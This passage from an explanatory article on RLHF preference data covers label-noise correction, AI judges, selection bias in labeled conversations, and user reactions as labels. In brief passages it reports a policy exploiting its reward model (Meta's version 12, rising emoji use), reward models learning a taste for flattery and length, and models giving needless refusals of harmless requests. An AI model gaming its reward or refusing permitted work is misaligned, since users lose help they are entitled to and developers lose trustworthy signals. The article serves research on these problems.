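| 20% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 25% | 98% | 3.89 |
| 30% | 110%, which is impossible | Grows without limit |

If the assumed error rate is too low, the corrected loss leaves part of the distortion in place. Assuming too high a rate is more dangerous, because once it exceeds the share of labels for the less popular response, the loss has no minimum. The reward model can then keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between the two responses' scores. This also happens when each pair has only one label, even if the assumed rate is correct, so the corrected loss depends on short training and similar comparisons to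 limit the scores.

A single error rate also fails when some comparisons are harder than others. Suppose 90% of people would choose A over B on each of two pairs, but labelers err 5% of the time on the easy pair and 35% on the hard one. The recorded shares are then 86% and 62%. Correcting both with the average error rate of 20% gives 110% for the easy pair and 70% for the hard one. When a reward model is fitted to these corrected shares, the gap between its scores for A and B grows without limit on the easy pair and is 0.85 instead of 2.20 on the hard one. *When Human Preferences Flip* therefore gives each comparison its own error rate. Noisy labels alone are generally not enough to identify these rates.

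Label smoothing looks similar but has a plus sign where the correction has a minus:

(1 − α)L(chosen, rejected) + αL(rejected, chosen)

Label smoothing treats every label as slightly uncertain. With one label on a pair, the standard loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whereas the loss with smoothing at α = 0.2 is lowest at a gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. This stops the reward model from becoming overconfident about a label that may be wrong. But smoothing also shrinks gaps that errors have already shrunk. In the 74% example, it reduces the gap from 1.05 to 0.59, further from the correct 2.20. That may be why smoothing helped the reward model in the film-review test but made DPO worse.

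### Letting reward models vote on the labels

Other methods look for the individual labels that are wrong. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. For every comparison, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of comparisons, so even after training on these labels, the models on average scored the rejected response higher.

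To check whether these averages were informative, the researchers sorted a separate set of comparisons by them and asked GPT-4 to label each one. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 comparisons with the highest averages, 54.4% of those near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Reward models trained only on the lowest tenth of the training data, or only on the next tenth, did worse than guessing. Reversing the labels in these two groups made them useful for training.

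*RLTHF* (2025) went further, reversing the 25% of HH-RLHF labels and 20% of summary labels that its model disagreed with. In both cases, DPO on the altered data beat DPO on the original, and the paper concludes that the reversals corrected more errors than they introduced. They must still have introduced quite a few, because if at most 20% of HH-RLHF's labels are wrong, as the evidence above suggests, at least a fifth of the labels reversed there were not errors.

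Suspicious labels can be deleted or reversed, but reversing them helps only if more than half are wrong, leaving ties aside. In Google's audit, Gemini found errors in about a third of the suspicious labels, so reversing them all would have done more harm than good. The number of suspicious labels may also be arbitrary. In one method that *Clean First, Align Later* tests, the developer decides in advance what percentage of the comparisons to treat as wrong, then picks those with the smallest reward gaps.

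Overconfident models make this kind of filtering worse. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) used public preference models to estimate how people would choose. It first adjusted the models' probabilities to match the observed choices in half of the data, and the adjusted probabilities fit the other half better than the original ones did. Filtering seems safer for code than for open-ended conversation. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) suggests that syntax errors and missing features make it easier for both people and reward models to recognize the better program.

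### Tracing harm back to individual labels

A reward model that learned its labelers' taste for long answers will not flag the labels that taught it. Influence functions avoid this by using a small set of trusted comparisons as the standard. They estimate how the loss on that set would change if one training comparison counted slightly more:

influence = −(gradient of trusted loss) × (inverse curvature) × (gradient of the comparison's loss)

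The gradients describe how each loss responds to small changes in the model's parameters, and the curvature describes how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises with such changes. A positive influence means the label makes the reward model worse on the trusted set.

The exact calculation is impossible for a large model, so Min and colleagues approximated the curvature and compressed each comparison's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Scoring 100,000 comparisons then took about 11 hours instead of 29.

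They first tried the method on 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF in which they had reversed some labels to favor longer responses. The trusted set contained comparisons whose chosen response was both helpful and short. The method gave a reversed label a higher influence than an unaltered one 80% of the time. When they reversed labels to favor flattery instead, the figure was 71%. Other statistical methods reached about 60%, and chance would be 50%.

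Then they applied it to the original labels, and people reviewed the 100 most harmful comparisons alongside 100 random ones:

| Comparisons | Wrong label | Correct label | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

A reviewer would therefore find errors 3.6 times as fast by starting with the flagged comparisons instead of random ones. Automatically reversing all 100 flagged labels would be much less useful, because it would fix 47 and break 38. The random sample is also one of the few human estimates of HH-RLHF's error rate. Its 13% error rate comes from only 100 comparisons, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 21%. This supports the middle and upper part of the range from the AI-based checks.

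The trusted set can be small, since fifty comparisons were enough to detect the artificial length bias. But those comparisons had to resemble the training data. When they came from another dataset, the 80% fell to 62%.

Influence functions could also help train labelers. In a simulation, the researchers used an expert's few hundred labels to show which of a novice's labels did the most harm, and adjusted the novice's priorities accordingly. The novice's agreement with the expert rose by 15.8%, though the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%. Both labelers were simulated. They always agreed on how correct or clear a response was and differed only in how much weight they gave these qualities.

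### Leaving out labels that contradict their neighbors

SelectiveRM, the method that Pan and colleagues proposed alongside their Cleanlab estimates, needs no trusted labels. It works with ratings of single responses and filters them during training:

1. A fixed language model converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers, so that similar texts are close together.
2. The reward model being trained predicts a rating for every response in the batch.
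3. The method calculates a cost for matching each recorded rating with each prediction. The cost is low if the two texts are similar and the rating is close to the prediction.
4. It finds the cheapest way to match a fixed share of the ratings, such as 80%, and leaves the rest out.
5. The reward model trains on the matched ratings, and the process repeats.

Matching at the lowest total cost is a mathematical problem called optimal transport. The ordinary version must match every rating, so the reward model has to fit the wrong ones too. Matching only a share of the ratings leaves out those that differ most from the predictions for similar texts. The best share was roughly one minus the error rate, so the developer still needs some idea of that rate.

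The researchers tested SelectiveRM on three datasets after converting the ratings to binary labels and reversing some of them. They measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. SelectiveRM raised R² from 0.09 to 0.31 on HelpSteer, from 0.40 to 0.46 on UltraFeedback and from 0.64 to 0.77 on PKU-SafeRLHF. It beat the best of 15 rival methods on each dataset, but by no more than about 0.03. Policies trained with the resulting reward model were also somewhat safer. On one set of harmful requests, a Qwen model's safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

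Some of the same researchers later tried correcting doubtful labels instead of leaving them out. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often labelers reject each response when it is good and how often they approve it when it is bad. Estimating these rates separately means the correction can undo errors that are more common in one direction. In the earlier example, 60% of people would choose the shorter answer, but 40% of those people choose the longer one because it looks more thorough. The shorter answer therefore gets 36% of the labels, and dividing by 1 − 0.4 recovers the 60%.

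To learn the rates, CleanRM needs some correct labels, for which the researchers set aside 5% of the training data. They also tested a version with one error rate for all responses. These are the R² values when the simulated error rate varied from response to response:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Corrected loss, one error rate | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
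| SelectiveRM | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Separate rates clearly helped, but another reward model's predictions determined the simulated errors, so a neural network could probably learn their pattern. Tired or misinformed people may make less predictable errors. For a dataset the size of HH-RLHF, 5% would also mean carefully checking about 8,000 labels. CleanRM has so far been limited to single responses, with comparisons left to future work.

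### AI judges as labelers and assistants

An AI judge is far cheaper than a person, doesn't get tired and can read a long response to the end. The finding that AI labelers matched domain experts slightly less often than people did is from 2024, and current models are far more capable. On factual questions, they probably make fewer mistakes than a hurried crowdworker, especially if they can search the web or run code. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes language models with such tools as the only practical solution in some cases, unless the developer pays for experts.

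AI judges also have consistent biases, such as the taste for flattery described above, and using several of them helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave nine judges 1,000 items with known answers. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on less than one item. They were wrong together on 51. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

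9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

In about half of the wrong answers on these 51 items, judges reported a contradiction where there was none. Adding a tenth judge with the same tendency would not correct these errors.

A human and an AI judge may make more varied mistakes than two AI judges, so a developer can use their disagreements to decide which comparisons need a second person. Suppose one person and one AI judge label each comparison, a second person decides when they disagree, and all three err independently 20% of the time. The final error rate is 10.4%, the same as with three people, but each comparison needs only 1.32 human labels on average. The 3,000 human labels in the earlier example would then cover about 2,270 comparisons, which are as informative as 1,426 error-free ones. Labeling each comparison once gives the equivalent of only 1,080, so relabeling becomes a better use of money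 than new comparisons. The advantage shrinks if people and AI judges make the same errors, because a second person never sees the pairs that both got wrong. Checking a random sample of the pairs on which they agreed would show how common this is.

The published evidence for such combinations is encouraging but incomplete. *RLTHF* directs human effort to the comparisons that are hard for its reward model, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* uses human-verified labels to guide AI labelers. Min and colleagues' results suggest that a little trusted human data works better than an AI judge alone. At the same rate of false alarms, influence functions found 5 percentage points more of the artificial length errors and 15 points more of the flattery errors than GPT-4o did. Showing the AI judges up to 50 trusted examples did not improve them. These models are old, though, so the comparison is worth repeating.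 Google's audit used a much newer judge to arbitrate, but repairing the labels it rejected improved accuracy by only half a point.

### Does cleaning remove minority views?

Many of these methods treat a label as suspicious because it differs from other labels, so they can mistake a minority's sincere preferences for errors. In *CleanRM*, Pan and colleagues illustrate noise with two reasonable responses, one practical and one comforting. They suppose that the practical one is truly preferred, so a labeler who values comfort more counts as a source of error.

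The effect on the rewards can be large. Suppose 80% of people prefer practical answers, 20% prefer comforting ones, and nobody makes a mistake. The correct reward gap between the two kinds of answer is 1.39. If a filter removes half of the minority's labels, the gap rises to 2.08. If it removes them all, nothing in the data limits the gap. The tests of SelectiveRM and CleanRM could not detect this damage, because the researchers had created the errors themselves and treated the original labels as correct.

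Filtering can also remove difficult and unusual cases. *RLTHF* acknowledges that its lowest reward scores include both wrong labels and hard comparisons. Keeping only easy comparisons does not solve the problem, since the tenth of HH-RLHF with the largest reward gaps did not train the best reward model. Wang and colleagues think that such pairs let the model rely on superficial patterns. When labelers share a bias, a filter may even remove the correct labels. Pan and colleagues concede that SelectiveRM may struggle with errors that follow a consistent pattern.

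However, developers may have reason to separate conflicting preferences. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as formatting. Developers can keep both sides if they record what each preference is based on. The reward model can then learn, for example, that one answer is better for someone who wants practical help and the other for someone who wants comfort.

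Another safeguard is to repair only objective errors. Google instructed the AI judge in its audit to ignore matters of taste, and the specialists for *Multimodal RewardBench* looked for major errors and omissions. Discarding examples that labelers disagree on is also easier to defend when the question is factual. *Aligning Audio Captions* kept only the pairs on which all four labelers agreed, which removed 11% to 16% of the data, but the labelers were mostly judging whether a caption described the sound correctly. A trusted set for influence functions needs more care, because if everyone who labels it prefers short answers, the method will treat a sincere preference for detail as harmful.

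The most direct safeguard is to ask the same labeler again. Suppose 10% of labelers sincerely hold a minority view, and everyone clicks on the wrong response 20% of the time. Only 31% of the labels for the minority view are sincere, so a filter that deletes them all will mostly remove mistakes. If the labeler gives the same answer when shown the comparison again, the chance that the first label was sincere rises to 64%. If the labeler switches, that chance falls to 10%. This check requires one more label for each suspicious comparison. A labeler who was misled by a confident tone may well be misled again, so the second request should come with more time and a way to check the facts.

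## Which conversations get labeled, and does the selection matter?

A reward model learns from the conversations that labelers see, and most conversations never reach a labeler. Suppose a woman in Lyon spends two evenings asking a chatbot, in French, about her father's new medication. After forty messages, she asks how to raise her worries with his doctor. That last question would have to pass several filters before a labeler saw it.

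### From the chat window to the labeler

Permission is the first filter, because some users refuse to let the company train on their chats and others delete them. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified messages from about 1.1 million conversations for OpenAI. Even at this scale, the study missed part of ordinary use because it excluded users who had opted out of training, users who gave an age under 18, deleted chats, people who weren't logged in and all business plans.

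The later filters are easier to see in a public dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected about 40,000 comparisons. The prompts came from real chats in ShareGPT, to which people contributed their ChatGPT conversations, and WildChat, from a free chatbot whose users had agreed to publication. Automatic and manual checks removed personal information, profanity, and harmful or illegal content. These checks would probably have removed the conversation from Lyon, because it is about a named patient and his medicines.

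The researchers then sampled the remaining conversations by topic and complexity, or by language. About 2% of the resulting sample is in French. The researchers allowed at most 2,000 words of earlier conversation, which forty messages with a chatbot usually exceed. Labelers judged only the final reply.

NVIDIA also wanted to exclude text written by ChatGPT, so it kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with replies from other models. If a user had written "the second option sounds better", the second option in the new reply might differ from the one the user meant.

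After labeling, Wang and colleagues dropped every comparison in which any labeler judged both responses invalid, along with those on which labelers disagreed strongly. Both rules make the labels cleaner, but the first also removes requests that the models handled worst.

Filters that each look mild can together skew the data. Suppose short chats and long personal ones are equally common, and each of five filters keeps 95% of the short chats and 80% of the long ones. After all five, 77% of the short chats remain but only 33% of the long ones, which now make up 30% of the data instead of half.

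### Five sources of conversations

Anthropic's paid workers invented the conversations in HH-RLHF. They had to think of something to ask and had little reason to care about the answer. Wang and colleagues describe the prompts in datasets of that generation as simple and not very varied, and attribute this to the limited models of the time.

OpenAI took most of the InstructGPT prompts from customers trying out its models. These were real requests, but they came from people with access to a developer tool, before ChatGPT existed.

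Public comparison sites attract people who are curious about AI. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 135,634 votes cast on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, between April and July 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned software development or AI. In the OpenAI study, programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. The categories don't match exactly, but adding mathematics and data analysis raises the ChatGPT figure only to 7.6%.

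Many visitors to these sites are testing the models. Jung and colleagues found over 1,000 prompts that were only a greeting, and in 79% of these cases the visitor still picked a winner. The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" appeared 205 times. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) also reports high rates of repeated prompts on Chatbot Arena, both within a month and from one month to the next. A reward model trained on these votes would learn from many copies of the same prompts.

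LMArena's mix of conversations could still suit a coding assistant. Chatterji and colleagues cite a study in which programming made up 33% of work-related conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Ordinary use of chatbots also changes over time. Technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages to about 5% in a year, perhaps because programmers had moved to specialized tools.

A company with a popular product can label its own traffic, as Meta did for a model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model. Meta also collected conversations from vendors' staff, researchers and content specialists, and asked some labelers to challenge the model mildly.

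Such adversarial testing finds failures that ordinary users rarely see, so it gives a poor estimate of how common they are. By Meta's last version, about 20% of the replies in internal conversations were needless refusals, compared with under 5% in users' conversations.

### The French government's comparison site

*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison site that the French government opened in October 2024. Visitors type a question, read two anonymous answers side by side, continue the conversation if they like, and vote. By February 7, 2026, the site had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes.

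The site helps fill a gap in French-language data, since 89% of its prompts are in French, compared with 1.5% of conversations in an earlier collection from Chatbot Arena. But its visitors are not typical French chatbot users. The government promotes the site in schools and universities, and a national digital-skills course should bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. Science and technology make up 17.7% of topic tags, education 14.3% and health 3.2%.

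*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) collected ChatGPT histories from 300 people and found that health was the most common topic, at 10.1%. The comparison with compar:IA is loose, because the donors were frequent users in the United States and four European countries and the two studies sorted topics differently. Still, one would expect a difference in this direction. Visitors to compar:IA must agree to the reuse of their data before they start, and Termignon and colleagues think this discourages confidential and work-related questions. They also suspect that visitors write short prompts to test the models, and that the site's framing encourages questions about French culture.

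Before publication, a language model checks each conversation for personal data. If it finds any, the site withholds the whole conversation and its votes, which removes about 5% of conversations. Masking only the personal details would keep more data, but the team worries that it could miss some of them or distort the conversation's meaning.

The site requires no account and doesn't ask about age, education or occupation. This makes taking part easy, but nobody can adjust the votes to account for who took part. Developers can train on only some of the comparisons, because the terms for proprietary models' responses allow only analysis and evaluation.

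### Why long conversations get few labels

Conversations on comparison sites are short. On *BigCodeArena* (2025), a site for comparing models' code, 76% of conversations consisted of one request and one reply. Conversations on *Search Arena* (2025), where the models can search the web, were about as short as WildChat's and had shorter prompts. Conversations that users chose to share from five chatbot platforms were longer, averaging 4.6 turns in *ShareChat* (2025), where a turn is roughly one message and its reply.

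| Conversations | Average turns |
|---|---|
| WildChat, all users | 1.7 |
| BigCodeArena | 2.1 |
| WildChat, 300 frequent users | 2.6 |
| ShareChat | 4.6 |
| Donated ChatGPT histories | 6.0 |

The donors' frequent use doesn't fully explain their longer conversations, since WildChat users who met the same activity threshold averaged only 2.6 turns.

It also matters whether a developer samples conversations or turns. In the donated histories, the standard deviation was 17.8 turns, so some conversations were very long. A conversation picked at random has 6 turns on average. A turn picked at random is more likely to come from a long conversation, and the average length of the conversation around it is

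(17.8² + 6.0²) / 6.0 = 59 turns

The same calculation gives 8 for WildChat. Much of what the donors read from ChatGPT therefore came from long conversations, and labeling one turn per conversation would cover very little of it.

The most obvious reason to avoid long conversations is the time they take to read. A labeler who reads 250 words a minute needs two minutes to read two 250-word responses. If a 3,000-word conversation comes first, the labeler needs 14 minutes, seven times as long.

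Privacy rules also remove a larger share of long conversations. Suppose each turn has a 1% chance of containing personal data, independently of the others. A rule like compar:IA's then removes 1% of one-turn conversations, 18% of those with 20 turns and 45% of those with 60.

AI judges can read long conversations cheaply, but they have not always judged them accurately. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) consider human labeling of long contexts infeasible at scale. They had four AI judges compare answers to questions about long documents and to long reasoning problems. Most judges did well with less than 1,000 tokens of context, but at 4,000 tokens all four fell below 50% accuracy, partly because they ignored the required answer format or the context itself.

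These judges are old, and newer ones probably do much better. The correct answers also came from automatic measures, such as overlap with a reference text, so the test doesn't measure how well the judges predict human preferences.

To reduce the work of making long training examples, Tang and colleagues picked out the passages that mattered, had a strong model judge the answers using only those, and then put the remaining text back. Training on these examples, together with a second stage of training, raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score from 31.3% to 43.9% on a benchmark where guessing gives 37.5%. Human labelers could save time in the same way if someone can tell which parts of a conversation matter.

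### What a skewed mix does

Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of conversations differs between labeling and use but people's preferences within each kind of conversation stay the same. Every label is still correct, but some kinds of conversation have few labels. Dai and Fleisig note that labelers often work from a hand-picked set of prompts.

Testing a reward model on an unrepresentative selection of conversations can mislead the developer about its accuracy. If a reward model is right on 75% of short conversations and 60% of long ones, its accuracy is 73.5% on a test set with nine short conversations for every long one. If half of real conversations are long, its accuracy in use is 67.5%.

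Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of conversation helps only if the test set has enough of each. A test set of 100 conversations with this mix contains 10 long ones, so the measured accuracy on them will typically be off by about 15 percentage points.

The rewards themselves can also be wrong. Suppose 70% of people prefer the more concise response in short conversations, but only 30% do in long ones. Take the extreme case of a reward model that can't tell the two apart. On data that is 90% short, it sees concise responses win

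0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%

of the time and scores them 0.66 higher everywhere. With the mix found in use, the share would be 50% and the gap 0. A real reward model can tell a long conversation from a short one, but it may not have enough long examples to learn that preferences reverse. If the 0.66 gap carries over to long conversations and β = 0.1, the best possible policy multiplies the odds of a concise response there by about 760, although most people would want more detail.

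### Accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and newer responses

Labeled data can differ from real use in its prompts or its responses. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) found that unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses each made a reward model less accurate, and that unfamiliar responses had the larger effect. This is a problem for RLHF because training deliberately changes the policy's responses.

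DPO may be more vulnerable than a separate reward model to differences between the conversations that were labeled and those it meets later. A policy trained with DPO implies a reward for each response through the probability it gives that response. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compared these implied rewards with an ordinary reward model's. In one test, the training data were summaries of Reddit posts and the test data were news summaries labeled by the same people. In another, the prompts stayed the same but different models wrote the responses. The ordinary reward model was more accurate in both tests.

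*D2PO* (2024) tested how accurately a fixed reward model judged a policy's latest responses as the policy trained on its scores. A known reward supplied the correct answers. The reward model's accuracy generally fell, sometimes to about 50%, which is chance. With fresh labels added throughout training, accuracy stayed above chance.

The clearest figures from a real product are Meta's. Nie and colleagues trained a new reward model after each of four batches of labels in late 2024 and tested every reward model on every batch. The following table shows its accuracy when labelers judged the last reply in an existing conversation:

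| Latest labels used in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A month after the last labels it was trained on, a reward model had lost at least half of its advantage over guessing. When labelers chatted with the language model themselves, the reward model's accuracy was 61% to 67% on the batches it had trained on most recently and 50% to 55% on later batches. Retraining restored its accuracy each time without reducing it on older batches.

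A change in the conversations may not explain all of this drop. The team says it kept its labeling guidelines consistent, but it changed some of the questions it asked labelers as new problems appeared. Accuracy on a batch would also be too high if its training and test portions contained very similar conversations.

Scores also drop on public benchmarks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. *RewardBench 2* (2025) favors new prompts written by people, because models may already have trained on prompts from older tests. But the new test is also harder, so unfamiliar prompts can't explain the whole drop.

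### Collecting the missing conversations

A developer that knows which conversations are missing can set a quota for them. Meta found that its model often answered in English when users wrote in Hindi, and that its reward model favored English responses to Hindi prompts. It collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model and built new training data from failures in real traffic. On a difficult test set, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

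A quota works only for categories that somebody has thought of. Hindi was easy to identify because language is simple to detect. A developer is less likely to set a quota for people who ask about a relative's medicines late in a conversation that began with a recipe.

The results from D2PO and Meta suggest that a developer also needs fresh labels for each new version of the policy, even if the categories are right.

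### Can the reward model choose what to label?

Instead of labeling conversations at random, a developer can ask for labels where the reward model is least certain, a strategy known as active learning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one label gives about a reward gap is

σ(Δ) × (1 − σ(Δ))

This is 0.25 if the two responses are equally likely to win and 0.09 if one has a 90% chance of winning, so a label on the evenly matched pair is worth nearly three times as much.

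A reward model may predict that people will split evenly between two responses because it was trained on few similar conversations, or because it has correctly learned that people are divided. More labels help only in the first case. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a network that estimates how uncertain its own rewards are. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the Google DeepMind method matched conventional RLHF with 200,000.

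They also expect a million labels to match a billion, but that is an extrapolation. The tenfold gain comes from the whole method, which also updates the reward model and the policy as labels arrive. Given how quickly Meta's reward models went out of date, these updates may account for much of the gain.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of selection by giving random and active selection the same online updates. The active method picked prompts to which the policy's responses were least predictable, then the pairs of responses with the largest difference in implied reward. AI judges and reward models supplied the labels. Across tests of helpfulness, harmlessness and following instructions, active selection gave almost no improvement over random selection, and each training cycle took about 20 times as long.

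Selecting pairs did help one small model, Gemma-2B, whose general abilities sometimes collapsed when it trained on random pairs. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and the researchers tried only one selection method. Oh and colleagues conclude that the extra computing is hard to justify. Their conclusion is fair when an AI judge labels a pair for less than a cent, but less clearly fair when a person charges several dollars.

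Selecting which responses to label can work worse than choosing them at random, as it did for several earlier methods tested in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026). These methods found good responses, but the two responses in a pair were too similar in quality for the model to learn much from them. Methods that selected pairs for a clear difference in quality did better.

These methods can select only conversations that are already in the pool. Oh and colleagues drew their prompts from HH-RLHF and another public dataset, so their result doesn't show whether active selection would find neglected kinds of conversation in a product's traffic, where it might be more useful.

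### Weighting the labels already collected

A developer can also weight conversations in the same way as labelers. Suppose 900 of 1,000 labeled conversations are short and 100 are long, while half of real conversations are long. The weights are then:

- short: 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56
- long: 0.5 / 0.1 = 5

The weighted loss now has the right balance on average. By the effective-sample formula used earlier for labelers, however, the data is worth only

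1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360

equally weighted conversations, and a mistake in a long one counts nine times as much as a mistake in a short one.

Collecting more long conversations helps much more than weighting the few there are. Another 100 long ones would raise the effective number from 360 to 655, whereas 100 short ones would raise it only to 364. Even if a long conversation costs seven times as much to label, spending the same money on 700 short ones would raise it only to 376.

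The same cost means that the ideal dataset doesn't exactly match use. To get the most from a fixed budget in this example, a developer should label each kind of conversation in proportion to its share of use divided by the square root of its cost. Long conversations would then make up about 27% of the labels. For the price of the original 1,000 labels, the developer could have labeled 439 short conversations and 166 long ones, worth about 480 labels after weighting.

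Weighting requires knowing how common each kind of conversation is in actual use, which a company can measure in its own traffic but an outside researcher usually can't. Weighting also can't correct for a kind of conversation that has no chance of being selected for labeling, because there are no labels to weight.

### How Meta chose prompts from its traffic

Meta's selection for its character model combined several of these ideas. Nie and colleagues describe three steps:

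1. Filters removed conversations that raised privacy or safety concerns.
2. A model converted the rest into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and an algorithm grouped similar ones and removed near-duplicates.
3. The team adjusted the mix to match either real traffic or a chosen target. At least 10% of the samples had to be opening turns, and no character could supply more than 3% of the conversations. Other controls covered language, region, the user's purpose, conversation length, and the quality and difficulty of the prompt.

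The limit on characters is meant to make the sample differ from real use. If one character attracted 20% of all conversations, a proportional sample would teach the model a great deal about that character and less about the thousands of others.

The team also tested whether the age of the prompts matters. Starting from the same model, it ran reinforcement learning once with prompts from the latest version's traffic and once with prompts from earlier versions' traffic, and gave the two models to different groups of users. The model trained on recent prompts did 10.6% better on engagement depth, which measures how much active users engage, and 1.6% better on engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people use the product.

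These were prompts for the last stage of RLHF, where the reward model scores the responses and nobody labels them, so the experiment doesn't measure the value of fresh labels. It also measured engagement, which can differ from quality.

One likely reason for the result is that each prompt includes the earlier conversation, with replies from whichever model was in use at the time. Policies imitate those replies, so training on old prompts may give them an earlier model's habits. In another experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model, but the policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per response over 120 training steps.

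Version 12 showed why it helps to have more than one source of conversations. According to the reward model, it beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time on users' traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic. After release, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team has since treated a large difference between the two figures as a warning that the policy is exploiting the reward model.

### Typical conversations or hard ones?

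A sample that matches real use contains mostly easy requests. If one conversation in 1,000 concerns a possible overdose, a matched sample of 10,000 contains about 10, too few for training or testing. It makes sense for a developer to collect more hard cases, but the developer then has to decide which cases count as hard.

Meta's team first looked for difficult prompts by choosing those with low average reward scores. But reward scores aren't comparable across prompts, and longer conversations got lower scores whatever their difficulty. The method selected four times too many role-playing and romantic conversations. The team switched to prompts whose responses varied widely in score, because responses to a difficult prompt tend to differ more in quality. The new method may still favor prompts on which the reward model is erratic.

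Oversampling hard cases can also affect how the model handles ordinary ones. If many of the labeled conversations come from people trying to provoke harmful answers, the reward model may learn that refusing is usually best, and the policy may then refuse harmless requests that look similar. Weighting the hard cases down to their real frequency prevents this, but it also reduces their influence on the kinds of conversations the developer collected them for. How much extra weight a conversation about a possible overdose deserves depends on how bad a wrong answer would be, which can't be judged from how often such conversations occur.

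For testing, the conflict is easier to resolve. A developer who records each conversation's probability of being selected can oversample hard cases and still calculate the accuracy for typical use. Suppose a reward model is right on 80% of 500 ordinary test conversations and 60% of 500 hard ones. The raw average is 70%, but if hard cases make up 2% of real use, the weighted average is 79.6%. The developer should still publish the 60% figure, because it is more relevant to users with hard cases, such as someone asking about an overdose.

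## What goes wrong when users' reactions serve as labels?

A developer doesn't have to choose which conversations to label if users label them. Most chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some let people put a heart or another emoji on a response. A developer can also record what users do next, such as copying the response, asking for a new one or continuing to chat. The user decides both whether a response gets a label and what the label is. If satisfied and dissatisfied users react at different rates, the labels are a biased sample even when every label is sincere.

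### Cheap labels for a small share of responses

Reactions cost almost nothing to collect, and they come from the people the system serves, who know what they wanted. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examines 32 products that ask for feedback on their AI features, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Amazon's shopping assistant. It points out that feedback also helps companies find problems after release, and the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor for such problems.

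Few users rate responses. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analyzed nine weeks of conversations between 372 Google developers and the company's internal coding assistant. The developers used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%) and in 2% of conversations. At 0.6%, a product that sends 100 million responses a day would still collect 600,000 ratings in that time. Buying that many labels at a dollar each would cost $600,000.

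A product's design affects who reacts. Frik and colleagues found that feedback buttons were often hard to find and their wording was unclear, so some people with strong opinions may never find the button.

Users' follow-up messages cover more of the traffic. Nam and colleagues used a language model to rate the sentiment of each one and found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns. The model's ratings matched those of human readers 75% of the time. But about 7% of turns were negative and only 1% positive, because people complain to get a better answer and have less reason to write praise. The method also can't label the third of conversations that consisted of a single request, many of which may have ended because the answer was right.

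Continued chatting is the most plentiful signal and the hardest to interpret. At Google, conversations with negative sentiment lasted about 10 turns on average, compared with 6 for positive and 4 for neutral ones. Rewarding a coding assistant for longer conversations might therefore reward it for failing. In a chatbot meant for entertainment, a long conversation is more likely to be a good sign.

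### Equal satisfaction, unequal approval

Suppose a chatbot can respond to vague requests with either a final answer or a clarifying question, and each satisfies 70% of users. Satisfied users give a thumbs-up to 4% of answers but only 1% of questions, perhaps because they are busy replying to the question. Dissatisfied users give a thumbs-down to 2% of either. For 10,000 responses of each kind, the developer gets these labels:

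| Response | Satisfied users | Thumbs-up | Dissatisfied users | Thumbs-down | Approval among reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 7,000 | 280 | 3,000 | 60 | 82% |
| Clarifying question | 7,000 | 70 | 3,000 | 60 | 54% |

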